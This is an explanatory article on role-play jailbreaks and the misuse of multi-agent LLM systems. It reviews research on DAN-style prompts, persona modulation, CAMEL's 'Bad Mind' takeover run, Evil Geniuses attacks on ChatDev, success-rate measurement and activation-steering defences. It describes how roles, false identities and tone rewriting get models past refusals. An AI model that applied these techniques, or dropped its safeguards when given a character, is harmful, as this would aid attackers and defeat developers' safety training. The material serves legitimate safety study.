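# Misuse of multi-agent language model systems and role-play jailbreaks

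## What does it mean to misuse a group of role-playing agents?

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to answer or continue the text it receives. Companies that offer such models to the public also give them safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Jailbreaks are about as old as public chat models. *AutoDAN* (2023), a paper on generating them automatically, traces one early kind to 2022, when users asked the model to play a character with no restrictions. This is a role-play jailbreak, which gives the model a role or gives the user a false identity or setting.

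A role, which some papers call a "persona", is the character or job that someone tells a model to take on. Most roles are harmless. For example, a tutoring company will probably give its model the role of a tutor in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation begins.

An agent is a language model that acts over several steps, usually with tools, memory or messages to other models. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or share files while working on tasks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses a slightly narrower definition, in which the agents also interact autonomously and adapt their behaviour to one another. The survey calls the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts its principal.

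Misuse of a multi-agent system begins when its principal gives the agents a harmful goal. The first published demonstration dates from 2023, and real campaigns followed in 2025 and 2026. Researchers disagree about whether publishing such demonstrations does more good than harm. Much of the dispute is about uplift, which is how much a tool or publication adds to what an attacker could already do, and some is about timing. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a weakness gives the developer time to fix it before telling the public. This helps less with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because its developer cannot withdraw or patch the copies.

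### The CAMEL loop

The 2023 demonstration is a good first example because the system is small and its builders published most of the details of how it works. Chat models of the time needed a person to keep prompting them, and a person who knew nothing about a subject often could not write useful prompts about it. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, wanted to see whether a second model could take over the prompting, and were not trying to build anything harmful.

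A session starts with a human, who supplies an idea and two roles. In the paper's running example the idea is a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a Python programmer and a stock trader. The human need not know how anyone would build such a bot. Next a third model, the task specifier, turns the idea into a definite task: the bot should watch social media for positive and negative comments about a stock, and trade on what it finds. Then the conversation proper begins. The agent in the trader's role gives one instruction. The agent in the programmer's role answers with a solution and asks for the next instruction. They go on like this until the instructing agent declares the task done. (The paper's name for the instructing agent is the "AI user", which can mislead, since it is a model and no person sits behind it.)

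The paper puts the loop into two equations. Let M(t) be the record of the conversation up to step t, that is, all the pairs of instruction and solution so far. Let U be the instructing agent and A the answering agent, with I for an instruction and S for a solution. Then:

I(t+1) = U( M(t) )

S(t+1) = A( M(t), I(t+1) )

The instructing agent reads the whole record and writes the next instruction. The answering agent reads the same record plus the new instruction and writes a solution. The instruction and solution become part of the record, and the process repeats. In the experiments, U and A were the same model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, and differed only in their system prompts.

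Neither equation includes a human. People do all their prompting before the first step, in the texts that set the task and the roles, which is why Li and colleagues named the method "inception prompting". After that, the agents prompt each other. This is the feature that matters for misuse, because it lets a person start a long piece of work without being able to plan it.

The system prompts included a safeguard. The answering agent had to honestly decline any instruction that it could not carry out for physical, moral or legal reasons or for lack of ability, and explain why. The instructing agent's prompt also stated this rule. According to the paper's commentary, the rule keeps the answering agent from producing harmful, false, illegal or misleading information.

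That clause did not determine whether a conversation stopped, though. A session ended when the task was declared done. It also ended after three rounds without an instruction, when the agent that was supposed to answer gave an instruction instead, when the text reached the model's length limit, or when the session reached 40 messages. These last four conditions concern form or cost. A refusal did not end the session, so an instructing agent that met one could try a different instruction.

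The two agents were often clumsy at this. They swapped roles, or the answering agent repeated the instruction back or promised to do something and then didn't. Some pairs thanked each other and said goodbye over and over. In one printed case, the answering agent remarked that they seemed to be stuck in a loop, but the goodbyes continued. Li and colleagues generated 25,000 conversations for their main dataset, AI Society, using 50 roles for each side and ten tasks for every pairing. A session was supposed to end with a declaration that the task was done, but most ended in other ways, most commonly when the agents swapped roles.

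Even so, the method seemed to improve the answers. People compared the agents' solutions to 100 AI Society tasks with what gpt-3.5-turbo wrote in a single attempt. They preferred the agents' version in 76.3 percent of 453 votes and the single attempt in 10.4 percent, and called the rest a draw. I would not rely on the size of that gap, partly because GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed the agents' conversation into its final form but did not revise the single attempt. The paper also warns that human judges may favour longer answers. All the tasks were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show whether a second agent also improves the answers to harmful requests.

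### The "Bad Mind" run

The paper's appendix prints the trading-bot conversation under the title "The Good Mind", followed by a second conversation titled "The Bad Mind". In the second, the human's idea was to take control of the world. The answering agent played a hacker, and the instructing agent played an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities at least as broad as a person's). The task specifier expanded the idea into a short scenario in which the hacker helps the AGI disable the major powers' communications and rule in the chaos that follows.

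The answering agent responded to nine instructions with general advice on breaking into those systems and on winning and keeping power. It had refused none of them when its last answer reached the length limit.

This appears to be a failure of the clause about moral and legal reasons, since the first instruction in this conversation fits that clause about as well as any could. But the appendix prints the run's messages without the system prompts, and those messages could have come from either the standard prompts or a separate set for malicious tasks. That set, which includes a jailbreak, is in CAMEL-AI's *misalignment.py* (2023), a file of the project's code. If the run used it, the run is evidence about a jailbreak. If the run used the standard prompts, it is evidence that a plain instruction to decline did little to restrain the model.

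The run differs in two ways from someone typing harmful questions into a chat window. First, the task specifier turned a vague idea into a specific task, so the person behind the session did not have to choose a target or a method. Second, the instructing agent in CAMEL supplied all nine instructions. In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker has to think of each question, and an attacker who does not understand the subject soon runs out of good ones.

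In the loop, the answering agent also receives the goal one piece at a time. Later attackers have deliberately used a similar technique called decomposition, splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. The "Bad Mind" run is not really a case of decomposition, because the purpose is explicit in the early instructions and the answering agent could see the whole task anyway.

The run is a weak demonstration of danger. Two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo wrote text, but they used no tools and carried nothing out. Li and colleagues say that the agents in these studies had no contact with the outside world. In a separate trial, they built one agent that could run code and had it make pictures of camels and llamas. The text of the run is also generic. It is about as detailed as the chapter headings in an introductory book on computer security and contains no working code, so it probably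 gave almost no help to anyone who meant harm.

The conversation ends oddly, which supports this low estimate. The seventh instruction is to plan how to spare humanity any lasting damage from the blackout. The eighth and ninth are to explain how to keep the AGI's rule ethical and its decisions transparent. The answering agent proposes an independent oversight board and public consultations. This looks more like two models filling in the sections of a strategy document, which usually covers ethics near the end, than like the pursuit of a goal.

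The paper also gives no baseline for the "Bad Mind" run. It does not include gpt-3.5-turbo's answer to the same request made directly, with no roles and no second agent. If the model would have complied anyway, then neither the roles nor the cooperation explains the result, and strictly speaking there was no jailbreak. Hammond and colleagues exclude from their survey any risk that would arise in essentially the same way from a single AI system, and a single printed conversation cannot show whether the run would pass that test. The paper does not report how many attempts came before this one.

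Besides this run, Li and colleagues generated a larger Misalignment dataset. Their introduction describes it as a simulation of possible malicious applications, meant to demonstrate the potential risks of an unaligned autonomous agent system. They trained a smaller model on the paper's four other datasets (AI Society, Code, Math and Science) and tested the effect, but did not use the Misalignment dataset in those tests. The paper's evaluation also gives no figure for how often agents complied with the malicious tasks, so the dataset is best understood as a collection of examples. Li and colleagues put their generated datasets online under a licence that permits only non-commercial use.

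### Who wants the harm?

The description of that dataset doesn't distinguish a "malicious application," which has a malicious person behind it, from an "unaligned autonomous agent system," which may not. The terms for these cases vary a good deal between papers, and the easiest way to tell the cases apart is to ask who intends the harm.

A group of role-playing agents is misused when the person who directs them wants them to behave harmfully. Misuse differs from hijacking, in which an outsider who wants the harmful behaviour takes over agents that someone else runs for a legitimate purpose, and from misalignment, in which a model behaves harmfully though nobody asked it to.

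The trading bot can illustrate all three. If the trader sets the two agents to write false rumours that will drive down a share price, this is misuse, because the trader is the principal and wants the harm. Now suppose that the trader is honest, but the finished bot reads social media and a stranger publishes a post worded as an instruction to sell. If the bot follows that instruction, the stranger has hijacked it. Finally, if the trader is honest and no stranger interferes, but the bot, with no goal beyond making money, starts to spread false rumours by itself, this is misalignment. It counts as misalignment because no person wanted the rumours, whether or not the bot "wants" anything in the way a person does.

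By this test, the "Bad Mind" run is a simulated case of misuse. People wrote the idea of taking over the world and gave one agent the role of an AGI, and the ambition in the transcript came from those inputs. Li and colleagues describe the risk similarly elsewhere in the appendix, writing that existing models are not fully trained to be harmless and that malicious users can easily exploit them. The run is not evidence that agents left to themselves start plotting, as the dataset's name might suggest, because people gave these agents the plot before leaving them to themselves.

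The run does provide evidence about how far a model will go along with a harmful aim once someone has supplied it. This also concerns alignment in a looser sense, because a developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests wants it to refuse them in every role.

Some researchers use "misaligned" in a wider sense. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, counts an action as misaligned whether its cause is an outside attack or something inside the agent. In this sense, the bot that obeys the stranger's post is misaligned because it has left the trader's task. The researchers still had to treat the two kinds of cause separately when they built their test set. For outside attacks, they used existing benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in web pages and pop-ups, and kept only the runs in which the attack had worked. Cases with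 an internal cause were harder to find, so the researchers made some. They took a record of an agent doing a task properly, then had a language model choose from 13 templates of risky behaviour, such as deleting a file, and pick a step where the agent might plausibly have gone wrong.

I think the narrower usage is worth keeping, mainly because different problems need different remedies. Better refusals may stop a trader who asks for false rumours. They help less against the stranger's post, because a trading bot should generally accept orders to sell shares, and its mistake is taking one from the wrong person. Neither better refusals nor checking who gave an order would obviously stop a bot that spreads rumours unasked.

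The categories share methods. A role-play jailbreak can come from the principal, or an outsider can plant one in a web page for someone else's agent to read. In a group of agents, an outsider may also take control of one agent and use it to pass the harmful request to the others. This is still hijacking, because the outsider is the one who wants the harm.

### Measuring attacks

A single transcript shows that something can happen. To find out how often it happens, researchers assemble a list of harmful requests, run an attack on each and count. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds:

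attack success rate = (requests on which the attack succeeded) / (requests tried)

Almost everything depends on what counts as success, and the test can be lenient or strict. Three grades are enough for most purposes.

- **No refusal.** The attack succeeds if the model does not decline. An evaluator can check this cheaply, for instance by searching the answer for the usual phrases of apology. But an answer that wanders off the subject passes too.
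- **Partly harmful answer.** The model has to give some of the harmful content that the request sought. An answer may pass with gaps, or with mistakes that would make it useless in practice.
- **Fully harmful answer.** The answer has to meet the whole request, correctly and in enough detail to be of use.

Every answer that passes a stricter test also passes the more lenient ones, so an attack's success rate can only fall or stay level as the test tightens, and it may fall a long way. Suppose an attack on 100 requests gets past refusal 80 times, draws out some harmful content 45 times and produces a complete and correct answer 12 times. Then 80, 45 and 12 percent are all accurate success rates for the same attack. Readers learn little from a headline rate unless they know which test produced it, and they cannot compare percentages from two papers that use different tests.

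The "Bad Mind" run passes the first grade easily. I think it also passes the second, since some of the advice is of a harmful kind. It fails the third by a wide margin, because nobody could use it to take over anything.

The second and third grades are hard to tell apart because an answer can be fluent, confident and wrong. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) takes its title from this problem. A model that has stopped refusing may still be hallucinating, making up content that only looks like an answer. An evaluator needs real knowledge of the subject to tell the difference, and few evaluators have it for the most dangerous subjects. Many studies therefore use another language model to do the grading. Li and colleagues did so for their harmless tasks, and they caution that both human and model judges may be biased or unreliable on complex tasks. The same caution applies to grading harmful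 answers, perhaps more strongly, because a long list of vague steps can look like thorough help.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attacker who can try each request ten times and keep the best result will report a higher rate than one who uses the same attack once. The higher figure is not wrong, since real attackers can usually try again, but readers need to know how many attempts a reported rate allows.

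A chat model's only output is its answer, but an agent with tools can also do harm by acting, and what it writes may be a poor guide to what it does. An agent might draft an alarming plan and then fail at the first step, or it might delete files without writing anything alarming. Evaluators also have to decide whether to judge whole runs or single actions. The benchmarks that *When Actions Go Off-Task* draws on for outside attacks judge a run as a whole, while the paper's own test set has human labels for each action. If one action in a run of thirty is harmful, the first method records a successful attack and the second records one bad action in thirty. When several agents work together, one may refuse a harmful request that another carries out. Counting refusals would then make the system look safer than it is, so the more informative test for multi-agent systems is whether the group as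 a whole brought about the harm.

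## Why does giving a model a role weaken its refusals?

A model that refuses a harmful request when asked directly will sometimes answer it while playing a role. Users noticed this before researchers studied it. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

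Most of the people who shared jailbreak prompts seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and sharing theirs for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 in about eight months. When a prompt worked, other users copied it to new sites and wrote variants. Some Discord users asked each other to keep prompts off public sites to avoid detection.

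The earliest and most widespread family of jailbreak prompts derives from one called DAN, short for "do anything now". In it, the user repeatedly tells ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that it has become a character free of the usual rules. The first copy in the collection dates from January 2023. Prompts in later families were often longer and combined the role with other tricks.

### Character, fiction and false identity

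Suppose a model refuses to write a convincing letter for defrauding pensioners. The user could tell the model to play a swindler and ask again, ask for a chapter of a novel in which a swindler writes the letter, or claim to need a realistic example for training bank staff to recognise fraud.

These three role-play jailbreaks each change something different. Giving the model a character changes who is supposed to be answering, and placing the request in fiction changes what kind of text the answer belongs to. In both cases the user is open about the pretence, but the letter would work just as well on a real pensioner. A false identity changes who is supposed to be asking, while the model remains an ordinary assistant. Helping might be right if the claim were true, and the model usually has no way to check. A developer therefore can't train the model to refuse every such request without also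 turning away real bank trainers. The people behind a 2025 espionage campaign used this kind of false identity.

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording, and several of the largest groups fit this division. Prompts in the DAN family give the model a character. Those in the "Virtualization" group first set up a fictional world, and those in the "Narrative" group require answers to be written as a story. Many prompts combine several of these methods.

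Jailbreak prompts look much like harmless role-play. When Shen and colleagues mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which also ask ChatGPT to play someone. A filter based only on a prompt's general meaning would have trouble telling them apart.

### Competing goals and gaps in training

Developers train a chat model toward several goals. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Later, it learns to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that this training leaves two weaknesses.

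"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes "competing objectives" as one reason safety training fails. An attacker can write a prompt for which a refusal would go against what the model learned in pretraining or in learning to follow instructions. In one test, the attacker asks the model to open its answer with a cheerful sentence of agreement. The model complies because its training penalised refusing harmless instructions. In the text used for pretraining, a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening, so the model goes on to answer the harmful request. On GPT-4 this worked for 22 percent of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6 percent when the attacker asked for a plain greeting instead.

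On this account, DAN works in a similar way. Its prompt contains many instructions for playing the character, including one to start answers with the character's name, so an ordinary refusal would break several of them at once. The same idea extends to false identities. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists the claim that a request is "for research" as a case of competing objectives, since it strengthens the pull toward being helpful.

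The other weakness is "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that it never learned to use safely. For example, GPT-4 answered 34 percent of harmful requests when both the request and the answer had to be in a common computer encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3 percent, mostly because it could not understand the text. Wei and colleagues attribute DAN's success to competing objectives, but a gap in coverage could plausibly add to the effect, because safety training can include refusals by only a limited number of characters and attackers can always invent new ones.

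Their results for role prompts are mixed. They tested 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and labelled the answers by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was on topic, whatever its quality, which is a fairly lenient test. AIM, a popular role prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website, succeeded on 75 percent of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 97 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without any attack, each model answered 3 percent of the requests. AIM also includes detailed instructions and other tricks, so these rates do not isolate the effect of the role.

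A second role prompt from the same website, "Evil Confidant", never succeeded on GPT-4 when sent as a user message. When Wei and colleagues put it in the system prompt, it succeeded on 53 percent of the requests. The character was the same in both tests, so the difference is probably because the model gives more weight to its system prompt. This fits the competing objectives explanation well, and it matters for multi-agent systems such as CAMEL, which assign roles through system prompts.

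Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. As a side effect, the model also refused a harmless test question when it was placed inside one of these role prompts. The model was still vulnerable to other attacks, since for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded.

Wei and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained these models, so they had only indirect evidence for their explanation. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the explanation a prominent hypothesis and said that researchers did not understand well enough why safeguards fail.

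### The assistant as a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, begin from the idea that the helpful assistant is itself a role. After pretraining, a language model computes

P( next word | all the words so far )

A developer can turn a language model into a chatbot by starting the text with a short description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then whatever such an assistant would write. But the user's messages become part of the same text. As the conversation grows, the user can add to the description or override it, until the most likely continuation is what a different character would write. The training text contains many such characters, including villains from novels and rogue computers from science fiction.

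Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, who has not settled on a character in advance. They suggest thinking of it as keeping many possible characters in play, with a probability for each that changes as the conversation goes on. Their paper does not give a formula for refusals, but a simple version would be

P( refusal ) = sum over characters c of P( c | conversation ) × P( refusal | c )

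Suppose a model can answer as only two characters, a careful assistant who refuses a certain request 99 percent of the time and a swindler who refuses it 5 percent of the time. If the conversation makes the assistant 98 percent likely, the model refuses about 97 percent of the time. If a role prompt lowers that probability to 20 percent, the model refuses about 24 percent of the time. The assistant is as careful as before, but is much less likely to be the one answering.

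A jailbreak shows that a model can produce unpleasant characters, but Shanahan and colleagues argue that it doesn't reveal what the model is "really" like, because there is no hidden agent behind the characters with plans of its own. They add that this is limited comfort once a model can send email or move money, because an action taken in character has the same consequences as any other.

This account has an important gap because it covers models straight after pretraining, whereas refusals come mostly from later training. Shanahan and colleagues say that the effect of this later training on their metaphor is unclear.

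The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If competing objectives are the main cause, an attack's success should depend on how firmly the prompt rules out a refusal and how much authority it carries. If gaps in training matter most, any unfamiliar role should weaken refusals, whether the character is good or evil, and developers should be able to block known prompts but not new wordings. If the model is playing a character, the character's morals should matter a great deal. A model playing a wicked character should give harmful answers even to innocent questions, and might decline harmless tasks that are out of character.

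Shen and colleagues found evidence for two of these expectations. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rate of about 71 percent of the jailbreaks they tested fell below 10 percent. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts then raised their success rate from 47.7 to 85.7 percent, which is roughly what a gap in training would produce. They also found that ChatGPT readily wrote political campaign emails when asked directly, but declined in a role whose stated purpose was to satisfy men's desires, because campaign emails were not part of its job. That is hard to explain unless the character has some influence on what the model will do.

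### Persona modulation

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment with characters chosen to suit each harmful request. They listed 43 categories of harm that the companies' usage policies forbid, then used GPT-4 to automate most of the attack. For each category, GPT-4 wrote one question, proposed five characters who would be willing to answer it, and wrote three role prompts for each character. *Evil Geniuses* (2023) also automated the writing of harmful roles, for use against groups of agents.

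Shah and colleagues sampled three answers per prompt, for a total of 45 per category and 1,935 per model. They also asked each model every question 20 times with no role, a kind of baseline that CAMEL's "Bad Mind" run lacked. Another copy of GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers with no role | Harmful answers in a role |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.4% | 61.0% |
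| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 42.5% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.2% | 35.9% |

GPT-4 generated the prompts, and they worked unchanged on the other two models. Claude 2 did worst, although its predecessor, Claude v1.3, had resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried. The two papers used different prompts and tests of success, so this does not show that Claude got worse. Anthropic's training may have covered the prompts circulating at the time better than new ones.

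The automated attack took less than ten minutes and cost less than three dollars to produce the 45 answers for a category. Shah and colleagues estimate that a person working by hand needs one to four hours for a successful attack. When a person corrected the automated steps, the attack took 10 to 30 minutes and could draw out harmful answers to almost all of the questions.

The rise in the table combines a loss of refusals with a change in how GPT-4 answers questions it was already willing to answer. The published totals do not separate the two, so they do not show that GPT-4 refused nearly everything until it had a role. Several of the questions that the paper prints are harmless in themselves. One asks how someone might spread their perspective widely, and another asks about the roles of men and women in society. A model with no role can answer these questions fully without writing anything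 harmful, but in a role chosen for the purpose, such as an aggressive propagandist, it gives harmful answers to the same questions. This change in content is easier to explain if the model is playing a character, because there was no refusal for the role to overcome.

### Evidence from inside models

These arguments all rest on what models write, but researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A direction in the space of activations sometimes corresponds to a recognisable trait. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by shifting its activations along that direction, a technique called steering.

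Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic way to find such directions. Given a trait and a short description of it, the method generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. Then:

persona vector = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Anthropic tried this on two small open-weight models, mainly for evil, flattery and making up facts. Adding the "evil" vector made a model talk about unethical acts, which suggests that the vector helps cause the behaviour. The researchers also wrote system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait. The "evil" vector became active on the prompts that led to evil answers, before the model began to answer. This is some evidence that a system prompt puts the model into a character, which then shapes the answer.

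Anthropic gave models bad traits by training them on flawed data. The test was prompted by emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it behave badly in many other situations. Steering against the vector after training reversed the change but made the models less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better, because the model then had less need to learn the trait from the data. This lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge only slightly or not at all.

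In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters in three larger open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five system prompts for each role. They discarded the answers in which the model had not taken on the role and averaged the activations for the rest.

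The roles differed most along nearly the same direction in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and similar professional roles were at one end, and ghosts, bards and other fantastical characters were at the other. The models' normal assistant behaviour was very close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis as the average activations of the normal assistant minus the average over all the other roles. When they steered the models away from the assistant, the models began to invent human names and life histories for themselves. When they steered toward it, role-play jailbreaks produced fewer harmful answers. Usually the models still discussed the subject but gave harmless advice, and outright refusals rose only slightly in some models.

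Part of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues used the axis to steer two models that had only been pretrained, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports the weakest part of Shanahan and colleagues' account. Later training appears to select and adjust a character the model could already play, and Lu and colleagues conclude that this training ties the model to that character only loosely.

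One experiment comes close to testing the competing explanations directly. Qwen first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further its first answer lay from the assistant, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. When the first answer lay near the assistant end, harmful answers were very rare. An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation. Distance from the assistant seems to make harmful answers possible, but how often they occur also depends heavily on the character.

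The effect of a role can also wear off. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and at first answered every unethical question. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's activations moved back toward the assistant. When the user next asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused about half the time. Models can also drift away from the assistant without an attacker. All three did so in simulated conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI, although nobody had given them a role.

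To limit such movement, Lu and colleagues tried "activation capping". Let h be the activations at some layer, v the assistant axis (scaled to length one), and τ a minimum value. The model's activations become

h − v × min( h·v − τ, 0 )

Here h·v measures how far the activations lie toward the assistant. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ; otherwise, the formula changes nothing. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the assistant's average and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

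Capping cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent, or by "roughly 50%" in Anthropic's summary of the work. Scores did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, probably because the cap does not intervene while the model is behaving normally. Still, a model that gave harmful answers 70 percent of the time would give them about 28 percent of the time after a 60 percent cut. The cap also has to be applied while the model runs, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model could leave it out.

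### How far have the rates fallen?

The same study partly repeats the 2023 experiment. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of role prompt and question from a dataset they credit to Shah and colleagues. With no intervention, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of the pairs, compared with between 0.5 and 4.5 percent when the questions were asked without the role prompts.

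This is higher than the 36 to 61 percent measured in 2023, but the two studies used different judges, and the 2023 judge missed about a third of the harmful answers. Shah and colleagues checked that judge against human labels. Roughly corrected, their figures suggest true rates of about 50 percent for Vicuna, 59 percent for GPT-4 and 85 percent for Claude 2, assuming the judge made similar mistakes on all three. If so, role prompts worked about as well on the newer open-weight models as on the models of 2023. The newer models' rates are a poor guide to the leading closed models of 2026, because none of the three was at the frontier and all ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many recent models use.

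In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in 11 styles, such as fearful, curious, polite or threatening, without changing their content. Their study included some closed models. They distinguish this method from role-play because the model isn't given a character. But a frightened or curious tone suggests something about the person asking, which makes it fairly close to claiming a false identity.

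Panda and Rai tested 16 models on requests from three existing collections, rewritten in different tones. On one collection, HarmBench, the rewriting raised the success rate from 14 to 28.5 percent for xAI's Grok 4 and from 9 to 28 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A small version of Llama had the largest rise, about 57 percentage points. Size alone did not protect a model, as Llama 3.3 70B went from 10.5 to 63 percent while Qwen 2.5 72B went from 1.5 to only 7 percent. Fearful, curious and compassionate requests tended to work best, and hostile ones were much less effective. They suggest that models learn to associate such tones with being helpful, while safety training deals mostly with harmful requests in neutral language. This explanation combines both weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described.

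When another model first rewrote each request in a neutral tone, Grok 4's rate on HarmBench fell to 5.5 percent. That is well below the 14 percent for the original wording, so the rewriting probably removed more than the tone.

The increases in success rate may overstate the effect of tone. Each style on its own succeeded on only about 2 to 14 percent of requests, averaged over all the models. The much higher rates for individual models therefore probably come from counting a request as a success if any of its 11 versions worked. If so, the study compares eleven attempts with one, and some of the increase comes from trying more often.

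## Are several cooperating agents easier to misuse than one?

Suppose an agent refuses a certain harmful request 90 percent of the time. If someone makes the request to a group of seven such agents, the chance of success could be far lower or far higher than 10 percent, depending on what happens after a refusal.

Let r be the chance that an agent refuses and n the number of agents, and assume that each agent decides independently. In some groups every agent has to do its part, so any refusal stops the work. Then

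P( success ) = (1 − r)^n = 0.1^7 = 0.0000001

which is one in ten million. In other groups the work can go around an agent that refuses, so one compliant agent is enough. Then

P( success ) = 1 − r^n = 1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52

Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes, and their agents, often copies of one model, rarely decide independently. If the copies agreed perfectly, they would all accept the same tenth of requests and refuse the rest. The group would then succeed 10 percent of the time under either rule, whatever its size.

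Repeated attempts, which CAMEL allowed after a refusal, also make misuse more likely to succeed. If all seven agents have to comply, and each has a 10 percent chance of complying when asked once, the group's chance of success is one in ten million. If the group can ask each agent up to ten times, each agent's chance of complying at least once is 65 percent, and the group's chance of success is about 5 percent.

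One agent's compliance may make the next agent more likely to comply. Suppose the first agent complies 10 percent of the time, and each later agent, seeing the work already under way, complies 95 percent of the time. A chain of seven agents that must all comply then succeeds about 7 percent of the time. This is less than the 10 percent for one agent, because the chain fails whenever its first agent refuses. A group that does better than a single agent must therefore have some other advantage, such as a way around refusals, more attempts, or better work once it has agreed to help.

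### Evil Geniuses

*Evil Geniuses* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how the number of agents affects misuse. It compared single models with three frameworks, which are programs that set up a group of agents and pass messages between them. CAMEL has two agents and MetaGPT has five. ChatDev has seven and imitates a software company, in which executives decide what to build and other agents then write, test and document it.

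The researchers put a jailbreak adapted from DAN into the system prompt that describes the whole group, then sent harmful requests. They graded the results by all three tests of success, from no refusal to a fully harmful answer. These are the rates on their own set of questions:

| System | Agents | No refusal | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 88.89% | 41.67% | 15.28% |
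| CAMEL (GPT-3.5) | 2 | 94.44% | 34.72% | 29.17% |
| MetaGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5 | 98.61% | 47.22% | 31.94% |
| ChatDev (GPT-3.5) | 7 | 98.61% | 51.38% | 40.28% |
| GPT-4 alone | 1 | 61.11% | 30.55% | 20.83% |
| ChatDev (GPT-4) | 7 | 87.50% | 43.06% | 38.89% |

In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues used three agents to write harmful roles for individual agents in ChatDev. The first rewrote an agent's normal role, the second checked that the new version still suited the agent's job, and the third tested it on a harmful question. If either check failed, the first agent tried again. Roles written by the first agent alone got past refusal in ChatDev on 40.28 percent of questions, compared with 93.06 percent for the full group. Several agents were more useful to an attacker than one here, although much of the gain may come from being able to test and revise a prompt.

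The effect of a harmful role depended heavily on which agent received it. Altering only the chief product officer bypassed refusal on 80.56 percent of questions, and altering only the chief executive did so on 75 percent. The figure was 6.94 percent for the programmer and zero for the reviewer, who checks finished code.

Tian and colleagues explain these results by a "domino effect", in which one agent gives in to the jailbreak and its messages lead the others to do the same. They say this can happen when agents gradually take on the harmful values in each other's messages, or when one agent breaks a harmful action into milder-looking subtasks that the others are willing to carry out. They also list two simpler reasons why groups might be more vulnerable: some roles may be easier to attack than others, and a longer exchange gives an attack more chances to work.

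### Does the domino effect explain the rise?

The percentages fit a set of 72 questions, which matches the total of the counts in the paper's appendix. GPT-3.5 alone gave 11 fully harmful answers and ChatDev gave 29, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. The steps in between are less convincing, since MetaGPT's five agents gave only two more fully harmful answers than CAMEL's two.

A domino effect should show up mainly as fewer refusals. With GPT-3.5, there were few refusals to remove, because the jailbroken model alone declined only 8 of the 72 questions. ChatDev declined one. But the share of unrefused answers that were fully harmful rose from about 17 percent for the single model to about 41 percent for ChatDev. At the single model's rate, ChatDev would have produced about 12 fully harmful answers instead of 29. So nearly all of the rise came from more complete answers, which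 ChatDev is designed to produce as a framework for writing software.

With GPT-4, refusals did fall, from 28 questions to 9, and by the same calculation this accounts for about half of the rise in fully harmful answers. But Tian and colleagues attribute most of GPT-4's discarded answers to a separate content filter, and suggest that ChatDev got past it by writing programs and documents. A single agent that wrote programs and documents could get past the filter too.

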